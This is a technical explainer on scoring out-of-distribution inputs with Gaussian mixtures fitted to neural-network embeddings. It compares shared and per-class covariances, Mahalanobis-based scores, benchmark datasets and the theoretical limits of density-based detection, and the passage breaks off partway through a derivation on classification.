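# Gaussian mixtures on learned embeddings as out-of-distribution scores: shared spherical or full per-class covariance

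## What is an out-of-distribution score, and why compute it on embeddings?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. One family of methods uses embeddings, the vectors that a neural network (the encoder) produces from its inputs. These methods fit a Gaussian density, or a weighted sum of several (a Gaussian mixture), to the embeddings of the training data. They classify a new input as OOD if its embedding has low density under the fitted model.

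An image classifier needs such a check because its list of classes is fixed and its last step, the softmax function, spreads a total probability of one over that list. A network with ten classes of animals and vehicles will therefore return one of its ten labels for a teapot, a page of text or plain static. The label's probability is a poor warning. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between raw outputs into large differences in probability. Still, the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and it remains the usual baseline.

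### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors reduce each input $x$ to one number, the OOD score $S(x)$, which is higher when the input looks less like the training data. The detector rejects $x$ if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the user sets, and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, states the rule in this form. It counts an image as OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class.

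The score can come from the classifier's outputs, from the embedding, or from a generative model of the inputs. A score from any of these sources can support a decision to reject an input, but it cannot identify what is wrong with the input. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with scores for several kinds of images from outside it. Each kind's scores were distinct from those of the CIFAR-10 images but overlapped heavily with the other kinds' scores.

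Foreign inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. *OpenOOD* (Yang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, separated near OOD data, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, from far OOD data, which also differ plainly in style. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, photographs of bottles and apples are near and images of digits are far. This distinction is hard to draw for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means hard for the detectors of 2023, which differs slightly from the original definition.

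### AUROC and FPR95

Papers often report two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

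Suppose a detector scores 20 in-distribution inputs and four OOD ones. Eighteen of the in-distribution scores are below 3, and the other two are 5 and 9. The OOD scores are 4, 6, 8 and 10.

- For AUROC, compare every OOD input with every in-distribution one, which makes 80 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in all 72 pairs that involve the eighteen low scores, in three of the four pairs against the 5, and in one of the four against the 9. That is 76 of 80, or 0.95.
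- For FPR95, take the lowest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs. It lies just above 5. The OOD input with score 4 slips through, so FPR95 is one in four, or 25%.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 uses only one, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss a quarter of out-of-distribution inputs at a usable threshold.

The second name is ambiguous because papers disagree about which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so the name literally means the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as the sign of the score changes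 too.

### The test sets

A small number of image collections supply most of the evidence:

- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- **CIFAR-100** has the same number of images in 100 classes, and often serves as near OOD data for CIFAR-10 or the reverse.
- **SVHN** consists of house numbers cropped from Google Street View, and is far OOD for both CIFAR sets.
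- **ImageNet-1K** has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.
- **OpenOOD** fixes which sets to test against which. For ImageNet-1K the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.
- **NINCO** ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has 5,879 images in 64 classes outside ImageNet-1K.

NINCO was built because older test sets contained ImageNet objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K and found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 41.6% from SSB-hard. These images lower the score of a detector that correctly treats them as in-distribution. A flawless detector that scored the contaminated part of SSB-hard like any other ImageNet picture would reach an AUROC of only about 0.79 there. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked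 every NINCO image by hand, which makes NINCO the more trustworthy of OpenOOD's two near sets.

On this benchmark, the top-probability baseline with a standard ResNet-50 reaches an AUROC of 0.760 on the near sets and 0.852 on the far sets, which leaves plenty of room for a better out-of-distribution score.

### Why not model the images themselves?

The obvious way to get an OOD score is to fit a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs, use $-\log p(x)$ as the score, and reject inputs with high scores. Bishop proposed this in 1994, and by the late 2010s deep generative models seemed flexible enough to do it on raw pixels.

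In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that gives exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and found, surprisingly, that it assigned higher density to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Bits per dimension is the negative log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more probable. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. However, Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

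Part of the reason is what such models learn. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that transforms images into simple noise by invertible steps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined these steps in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each step predicts some of the pixels from the others, and the likelihood is high when the predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained only on clothing could predict the pixels of a handwritten digit equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues could explicitly train a flow to separate two datasets, so it had enough capacity, but ordinary likelihood training did little to encourage that separation. Detection improved when they trained flows on high-level features from an image network instead of pixels.

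Better density models have not removed the problem. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, repeated the test with a diffusion model, which learns to reverse a gradual addition of noise. When trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, it still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. They then fitted the same kind of model to embeddings from a ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10, and the likelihoods separated the two datasets far better. Their explanation is that distance between images in pixel space has little to do with content. Shifting an object sideways moves an image a long way in pixel space, while two unrelated scenes with similar colours can lie close together. An encoder trained to classify has to learn embeddings in which distance reflects content much more closely.

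*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports a large difference between the two approaches. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, the likelihood score of a diffusion model on images has an AUROC of 0.091, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A single Gaussian on embeddings from DINOv3, a family of large pretrained image encoders, reaches between 0.983 and 0.997, depending on the encoder's size. Flipping the sign of the pixel score would improve the SVHN result but would not make the method reliable, because the same score has an AUROC of 0.574 on photographs of faces, and flipping would push that below 0.5.

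This comparison somewhat favors embeddings, because DINOv3 was trained on a vast number of outside images and the pixel model only on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues' ResNet-18 provides a cleaner test because it was trained on the same images as the pixel model, although it also had labels. Pixel-based methods can detect SVHN well when they use something other than plain likelihood, and several in the same comparison exceed 0.95. Those same methods do much worse on near-OOD data, scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 against CIFAR-100, while the Gaussian on DINOv3 embeddings scores between 0.864 and 0.970.

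Embeddings have a drawback too. An encoder discards information that did not help in its training, so an out-of-distribution input that differs from the training data only in that information will look normal. Jaziri and colleagues give the example of a few blackened pixels, which are clearly anomalous in the image but barely change the embedding.

### The Gaussian density and its covariance

A Gaussian density describes a cloud of points by its centre and its spread. For an embedding $z$ with $D$ coordinates it is

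$$\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the centre. The covariance $\Sigma$ is a $D \times D$ matrix with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates off it. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-2$ pulls the formula apart:

$$-2\log \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu, \Sigma) = \underbrace{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}_{\text{squared Mahalanobis distance}} + \underbrace{\log|\Sigma|}_{\text{log-determinant}} + D\log 2\pi.$$

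The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ lies from the mean in units of the spread in each direction. If the embeddings have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, a point three units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 1, while a point three units away along the second has a squared distance of 9.

The log-determinant measures the volume of the cloud. A density must integrate to one, so a tight cloud has a higher peak than a wide one. If two classes in ten dimensions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 in every direction, the density of the first at its mean is $10^{10}$ times that of the second at its mean, although the Mahalanobis distance is zero in both cases. The log-determinant can strongly affect which input scores higher when each class has its own covariance, but it is a constant with no effect on the ranking when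 all classes share one.

The formula also helps to explain the SVHN result. Density is highest at the mean, but in many dimensions hardly any samples lie near it, because the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical sample is close to $D$. Foreign data that share the training data's mean and vary less around it will therefore score as *more* normal than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues also trace the result to the means and variances of the two datasets. The same thing can happen with embeddings unless the encoder places foreign inputs away from the training classes.

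With $K$ labelled classes, the usual mixture has one Gaussian per class, each with its own mean. We must still choose how constrained the covariance is and whether the classes share it. The general parameter counts below follow Boston University's *GMM Appendix B*, and the last column applies them to ten classes and 512 coordinates, the size of a ResNet-18 embedding.

| Covariance | Contours of equal density | Free parameters | $K=10$, $D=512$ |
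|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical, shared | Spheres, all the same size | $1$ | 1 |
| Spherical, per-class | Spheres, one size per class | $K$ | 10 |
| Diagonal, shared | Ellipsoids along the coordinate axes, all alike | $D$ | 512 |
| Diagonal, per-class | Ellipsoids along the axes, one shape per class | $KD$ | 5,120 |
| Full, shared | Ellipsoids at any tilt, all alike | $D(D+1)/2$ | 131,328 |
| Full, per-class | Ellipsoids at any tilt, one shape and tilt per class | $KD(D+1)/2$ | 1,313,280 |

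The means add $KD$ parameters in every row. The number of covariance parameters differs by six orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to estimate them from.

Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, concluded from experiments with five examples of each class that a common spherical covariance is sufficient for classification but that detection needs a full covariance for each class. The standard Mahalanobis score sits between the two, with one full covariance for all classes. The two tasks can need different covariances even though they start from the same embeddings and class means, because classification depends only on which class fits best, while detection depends on whether even the best fit is good enough. Which covariance works best for detection,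 and is it also the best one for classification?

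## How is a Gaussian mixture fitted to embeddings and turned into a score?

When the training data have class labels, fitting a Gaussian mixture to their embeddings takes only counts and averages. The method, Gaussian discriminant analysis, gives each class one Gaussian with the mean and covariance of that class's embeddings. It is post hoc, so it leaves the trained encoder unchanged.

1. Run each of the $N$ training inputs through the encoder, and keep its embedding $z_i$ and its label $y_i$.
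2. For each class $k$, which has $N_k$ inputs, compute a weight, a mean and a covariance, writing $\delta_i = z_i - \mu_k$ for an embedding's deviation from its class mean:
$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k}{N}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} \delta_i\,\delta_i^\top.$$
3. Add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\varepsilon I$, to each covariance, since an estimated covariance may have no inverse.
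4. Factor each matrix as $\Sigma_k = L_k L_k^\top$, where $L_k$ has only zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky factorisation).
5. Run a new input through the encoder and score its embedding $z$ by the negative log density:
$$S(z) = -\log\big[\pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_1, \Sigma_1) + \dots + \pi_K\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_K, \Sigma_K)\big].$$

Both parts of the Gaussian formula that depend on the covariance come from the factor $L_k$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of $L_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$, and the log-determinant is twice the sum of the logs of $L_k$'s diagonal entries.

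Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues fitted a mixture this way in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), with a full covariance for each class and a single pass through the training set. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses the negative log-likelihood under such a mixture to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

Implementations differ in the size of $\varepsilon$. The `pytorch_ood.detector.gmm` module in pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors, adds $10^{-6}$. Fortuna, an Amazon Web Services library whose version adapts Mukhoti and colleagues' code, first tries zero, then raises $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-10}$ to at most 0.1 until it can compute the density. Iwata and Kumagai learn the amount from data and divide it by the number of examples in the class, so it shrinks as the class gains examples. The choice can greatly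 change the squared distance. If a class's training embeddings do not vary in some direction, $\varepsilon$ is the entire variance there. A deviation of 0.01 in that direction then adds 100 to the squared distance when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, but only 0.001 when it is 0.1.

Software has to work with logarithms throughout. In 512 dimensions, a typical sample from a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction has a log density of about −727, and single-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-727}$ to zero. Implementations usually avoid this with the log-sum-exp trick. They add each class's log weight to its log density, subtract the largest of these totals from all of them, exponentiate and sum the results, take the logarithm, and add the largest total back.

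Factoring the covariance matrices takes on the order of $D^3$ operations per class, but is done only once. Scoring each new embedding then takes about $D^2$ operations per class. Memory can be the tighter limit. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 embedding, separate covariances occupy about 17 gigabytes in single precision, compared with about 17 megabytes for one shared covariance.

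### Fitting without labels

Without labels, it is unknown which component each embedding belongs to. The standard method is then expectation-maximization, which scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models*, the guide to a widely used Python library, presents as the way to fit such mixtures. It starts from a guess at the $K$ components and alternates two steps. The expectation step computes, for each embedding, the probability that each component produced it:

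$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}.$$

The maximization step recomputes the weights, means and covariances with the formulas for labelled data, except that embedding $i$ counts towards component $k$ with weight $r_{ik}$. Each round either raises the likelihood of the training embeddings or leaves it unchanged, and the procedure stops when the gains become negligible. Fitting with labels is the same as doing one maximization step in which every $r_{ik}$ is 0 or 1.

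The result of expectation-maximization depends on the starting guess, because it climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. A component can also shrink onto a handful of points, and its density then grows without limit. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, guard against this collapse by penalizing very small variances. Their detector, LatAD, looks for faults in industrial plants, where normal operation consists of many unlabelled regimes, such as start-up, idling and steady load.

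The user must also choose $K$. A common method is to fit several values and keep the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is $-2$ times the log-likelihood plus $\log N$ for every free parameter. On normal data from three industrial testbeds, BIC was lowest at 22, 24 and 25 components. Apartsin and Aperstein still scored inputs with a separate mixture of 80 components, because the data within a single regime are not Gaussian and several small components can fit them better than one large one.

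BIC penalises extra components heavily when the covariances are full. At $D=512$ each one adds 131,841 parameters, so with 50,000 training embeddings it must raise the average log density by about 14 nats (units of natural logarithm) to improve the BIC. People working with unlabelled data often constrain the model or reduce the embedding's dimension instead. Apartsin and Aperstein use diagonal covariances in a latent space of 10 to 16 dimensions. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), a paper on robot control, first projects its features onto 64 dimensions by principal component analysis.

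Labels make the mixture easy to fit, but the result is not necessarily the best density model of the embeddings. The closed-form estimates maximise the joint likelihood of embeddings and labels, whereas expectation-maximization maximises the likelihood of the embeddings alone. Mukhoti and colleagues show on a synthetic dataset with three classes and 4% wrong labels that these two objectives have different optima, and that neither optimum gives the best classifier. They therefore classify with the network's softmax layer and use the mixture only for its density. They still use the closed-form fit because it is simple and did well enough in their experiments.

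### A worked example

Take two components in two dimensions with equal weights and spherical covariances, and score the point (4, 0).

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Variance in each direction | 1 | 9 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance of (4, 0) | 16 | 4 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | 4.39 |
| Log density | −9.84 | −6.04 |
| Log density plus log weight | −10.53 | −6.73 |

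The point is closer to A in ordinary distance, at 4 units against 6, but closer to B when distance is measured in each component's own standard deviations, at 2 against 4. B is wider, so its peak is lower. This lowers its log-density by half the log-determinant of its covariance, or 2.2 nats, but B still supplies about 98% of the density at the point. The logarithm of the sum of the two weighted densities is −6.71, so the OOD score is 6.71.

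### The log-determinant in high dimensions

The log-determinant penalizes wide components more heavily in higher dimensions. For a spherical covariance with standard deviation $\sigma$, half the log-determinant is $D \log \sigma$. Tripling the standard deviation therefore lowers the log-density through this term by 2.2 nats in two dimensions, but by about 562 nats at $D=512$. For the wide component to match the narrow one's density at $D=512$, an embedding's squared Mahalanobis distance to the wide component must be smaller by about 1,125.

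The log-determinant is essential for deciding which class an embedding belongs to. If A and B are extended to 512 dimensions, with the same variances and with their means still 10 units apart, a typical member of A has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 512 to its own mean and only about 68 to B's, because every squared deviation from B's mean is divided by 9. Distance alone would assign it to B, but adding the log-determinant assigns it to A by a wide margin.

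The same term can make OOD detection worse. Suppose the two classes lie very far apart, so that a typical member of B has a log density about 562 nats lower than a typical member of A. Members of A have an average squared distance of 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A foreign input near A with a squared distance of 1,512 is about 31 standard deviations above that average, but its log density is only 500 nats below that of a typical member of A. It therefore scores as more normal than a typical member of B, and a single threshold loose enough to accept most of B will accept it too.

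Leaving the term out gives a different score, and software does not always make clear which one it computes. The documentation of pytorch-ood's mixture detector gives the full negative log-likelihood, but the code returns only the smallest Mahalanobis distance, divided by $D$, even though it also computes the log-determinants and the weights. When each class has its own covariance, this can change the ranking of inputs, contrary to a comment in the code that justifies the choice on grounds of numerical range. In the two-dimensional example, (2.2, 0) has a larger smallest squared distance than (4, 0), 4.84 against 4, but a lower negative log density, 4.91 against 6.71. The distance therefore ranks (2.2, 0) as more foreign, while the density ranks it as less foreign. *Act, Think or Abstain* also calls the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component a "GMM score". Comparing published results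 for "a Gaussian mixture" therefore requires checking which formula produced them.

### From density to Mahalanobis distance

The difficulty disappears if all classes share one covariance $\Sigma$. Write $d_k^2(z)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to the mean of class $k$. With equal weights, the negative log density becomes

$$S(z) = C - \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} d_k^2(z)\right),$$

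where the constant $C$ collects the log-determinant, the powers of $2\pi$ and $\log K$. None of these affects the ranking. An exponential falls off so fast that the nearest class usually dominates the sum. Keeping only that largest term, and dropping $C$ and the factor of one half, leaves

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(z) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k).$$

This is the Mahalanobis score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They estimate $\Sigma$ by averaging the outer products $(z_i-\mu_{y_i})(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top$ over the whole training set, which equals the average of the per-class covariances weighted by the class weights. Because the estimates have a closed form, adding a class later takes little computation, only computing its mean and blending its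 covariance into the shared one.

The full method of Lee and colleagues also shifts each test input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which tends to separate in-distribution and OOD inputs further, and combines scores from several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as OOD data, the plain score on a ResNet reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the top softmax probability. With both additions it reached 0.991. The additions have settings to tune, and Mukhoti and colleagues object that the competitive results relied on held-out OOD data to tune them. A mixture density uses no such data, so the plain score is the fairer comparison for it.

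### Summing over classes or taking the nearest

Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for keeping the sum. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is the logarithm of the sum above, with the shared covariance and without the constant. In one of their examples, two classes on a line have means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The points 0 and 4 are equally far from their nearest class mean, so the Mahalanobis score is the same for both. GEM is higher at 0, where the density is twice as high because both classes contribute to it.

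That factor of two is only 0.69 nats, and the difference can never become large. For $K$ classes,

$$\max_k\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}d_k^2\right) \;\le\; \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}d_k^2\right) \;\le\; \max_k\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}d_k^2\right) + \log K.$$

Only a point equally far from every class reaches the upper limit, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. By comparison, half the squared distance of genuine class members in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of 16 nats. The two scores should therefore perform almost identically, and they did when Morteza and Li tested both on the embeddings of a Wide ResNet. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as training data was 0.9323 for the sum and 0.9324 for the nearest class. With CIFAR-100 it was 0.8267 and 0.8270.

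Unequal weights are another matter. Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a weighted sum penalises rare but valid groups. If a plant spends 0.1% of its time starting up, the start-up component has a weight of 0.001, and even a perfectly normal start-up loses 6.9 nats of log density. An operator would then see false alarms at every start-up. They propose to score by the nearest component and leave its weight out:

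$$S_{\text{near}}(z) = -\max_k \log \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

This drops the weights and replaces the sum with a maximum, but only dropping the weights removes the penalty. A sum with equal weights would remove it just as well.

Their own experiments do not show a benefit in detection either. On faults that leave every sensor within its usual range, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.694 on WADI, a water-distribution testbed, while the unweighted nearest component had 0.665. The figures were 0.802 and 0.797 on HAI, an industrial control testbed, and 0.952 and 0.922 on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. However, the sum used a mixture of 80 components and the nearest-component score used a different one with 20 or 40, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. AUROC is also a poor measure of false alarms in rare regimes, because a regime that makes up 1%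 of the normal data can change it by at most 0.01, even if the detector raises a false alarm every time.

Dropping the weights, and so weighting all classes equally, therefore makes sense if the user wants to tolerate rare normal states as much as common ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the choice makes no difference because all classes have the same number of training images.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

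The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations over every direction of the latent space, including directions that have nothing to do with the difference between familiar and foreign inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, remove much of this noise by subtraction. They fit one additional Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training embeddings regardless of class. With $d_0^2(z)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance under that Gaussian, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

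$$S_{\text{relative}}(z) = \min_k d_k^2(z) - d_0^2(z).$$

This is a ratio of two densities in disguise. If $p_k$ is the Gaussian of class $k$ and $p_0$ the Gaussian for all the data, then

$$\log \frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_k^2(z) - d_0^2(z)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}.$$

The last term is the same for every input and class, so ranking inputs by relative distance reverses their ranking by largest log ratio. The score measures how much better the best class explains an embedding than the training data as a whole does.

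If a coordinate of the embedding has the same mean in every class, its spread within a class equals its spread across the whole dataset. Both distances then contain the same term for that coordinate, and the subtraction cancels it. In a coordinate that separates the classes, the overall spread is much larger than the spread within a class, so the subtracted term is small and most of the coordinate's contribution to the score remains.

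Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as near OOD data. They split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of the covariance, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. OOD images were clearly farther away than in-distribution images in the 120 directions of largest variance, and about equally far in the others. Those other directions contributed much of the total distance and made the difference harder to detect. Subtracting the background distance reduced their contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. In a simulation where only one coordinate separated the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.

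The gain was larger on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria (0.531 to 0.690) and smaller with CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data (0.885 to 0.897). But for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative score did worse than the plain one, at 0.931 against 0.944. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a broad set of modern image encoders with ImageNet as training data. The relative score beat the plain one in most settings, and the margin was largest for encoders not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

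This cancellation can make the relative score miss an input that is unusual only in a direction common to all classes. Such an input gets a high Mahalanobis score, but its relative score hardly changes because both distances grow together. The method was designed for near-OOD data and suits it, but it is less obviously suited to inputs that are unusual in every respect.

### What holds if embeddings really are Gaussian

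Morteza and Li analyze these scores under the assumption that in-distribution embeddings follow a Gaussian mixture with equal weights and a shared covariance. Their ideal detector accepts an embedding whenever its true density exceeds a threshold. They prove that GEM makes the same decisions as this detector once the threshold is converted to the logarithmic scale. When the classes have unequal sizes, a version of GEM with class weights does the same. The Mahalanobis score does not match the ideal detector exactly, for the reason shown in the example with points 0 and 4.

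The top softmax probability fails much more seriously. In the same example, the point at 8 lies six standard deviations from the nearest mean, yet a perfect classifier assigns it to the right-hand class with near certainty because the other class is farther away. At 0 the classifier gives the two classes equal probability, although the density there is more than ten million times higher than at 8.

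Another theorem by Morteza and Li covers OOD data that form a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the classes. They measure separation as the average density score (without the logarithm) of in-distribution embeddings minus that of OOD embeddings. This difference is at most a quantity proportional to the Mahalanobis distances between the OOD centre and the class means, so it must fall to zero as the OOD data move onto the classes. They also show that the average score of OOD data tends to zero as the distance grows.

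The simulations used 20,000 in-distribution samples, with the class means at equal distances from the origin and at right angles to each other, and the OOD data at the origin. The false positive rate fell as the means moved farther from the origin, and rose with the number of dimensions and the number of classes. Adding dimensions makes squared distances vary more without widening the average gap between OOD samples and class members. With unit variance and means 10 units from the origin, an OOD sample's squared distance to a given class mean is larger than a class member's by 100 on average in any number of dimensions, but the standard deviation of a member's squared distance grows from 14 in 100 dimensions to 45 in 1,000. Adding classes gives an OOD sample more chances to fall close to one of them.

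The theory predicts these directions correctly but does not predict detection rates. The difference in average score can be calculated exactly for this arrangement. At a distance of 10, going from one class to 100 reduces that difference by about one part in a billion, while the simulated false positive rate rises visibly with the number of classes. The few samples that land unusually close to a mean dominate the averages, but detection depends on all the samples.

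### The density depends on the coordinates

The word "ideal" in these results depends on the assumption that low density in the latent space is the right definition of foreign. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) dispute this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, and their objection applies even with unlimited data and a perfect density estimate.

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when one stretches the space. If an invertible map $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, the new density is

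$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{\left|\det J(x)\right|},$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ and its determinant measures how much $f$ expands volumes around $x$. Suppose that a one-dimensional embedding spreads 80% of in-distribution inputs evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% evenly between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.8 and 0.2. Now stretch the first interval to eight times its length and leave the second alone. The densities become 0.1 and 0.2, and the ranking has reversed. Nothing about the inputs has changed, and one can undo the map without loss.

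Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any continuous scoring function that stays above some positive number, an invertible map can transform the data so that the density at every point equals that score. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Training an encoder to make its embeddings standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that anomalies will land where the density is low. The same constructions defeat the typicality test, which rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or low.

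An invertible linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so it doesn't change the ranking of embeddings by true density. Its effect on a fitted Gaussian depends on the covariance. If a full covariance is refitted after the map, every Mahalanobis distance stays the same, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. With a spherical covariance, the relative distances can change, because doubling one coordinate makes it count four times as much in the squared distance. Anyone who chooses a spherical covariance is therefore trusting the encoder to have put all coordinates on a sensible scale.

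In reply to their own objection, Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring by a ratio of two densities, $p(x)/p_{\text{background}}(x)$. At each point, the map expands volume by the same factor for both densities, so the factor cancels. In the example, suppose the background is uniform over the original interval from 0 to 2, with density 0.5. The ratios are then 1.6 and 0.4. After stretching, the background densities are 0.0625 and 0.5, and the ratios are still 1.6 and 0.4.

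A density ratio requires choosing a background distribution, which means guessing how anomalies are distributed. Plain density scoring makes such a guess implicitly, because it is a ratio against a uniform background in the encoder's coordinates. Relative Mahalanobis distance makes the guess explicit by using a single broad Gaussian fitted to all the training data as its background, but this only partly removes the dependence on coordinates. The ratio stays the same if both densities are carried through the same map, whereas fitting new Gaussians after a nonlinear change of coordinates gives different densities and, in general, a different ranking. For a method that always refits Gaussians, the choice of encoder therefore remains part of the definition of an anomaly.

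## Why can a shared spherical covariance be enough for classification?

A classifier only has to compare classes at a single embedding, so anything that affects all classes equally drops out of its decision. Bayes' rule shows what drops out. If each class has one Gaussian, the probability that an embedding $z$ belongs to class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{p(z)}, \qquad p(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j).$$

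The denominator $p(z)$ is the mixture density, and its negative logarithm is the OOD score. Because $p(z)$ is the same for every class, it does not affect which class is most probable. A mixture can therefore assign the right labels even when its density estimate is badly wrong.

### The quadratic term cancels

Suppose all classes share one covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the numerator, multiplied out, is

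$$-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;+\; \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k \;+\; \log \pi_k \;+\; \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the only one quadratic in $z$, and it does not depend on $k$. It cancels along with the constant, which leaves

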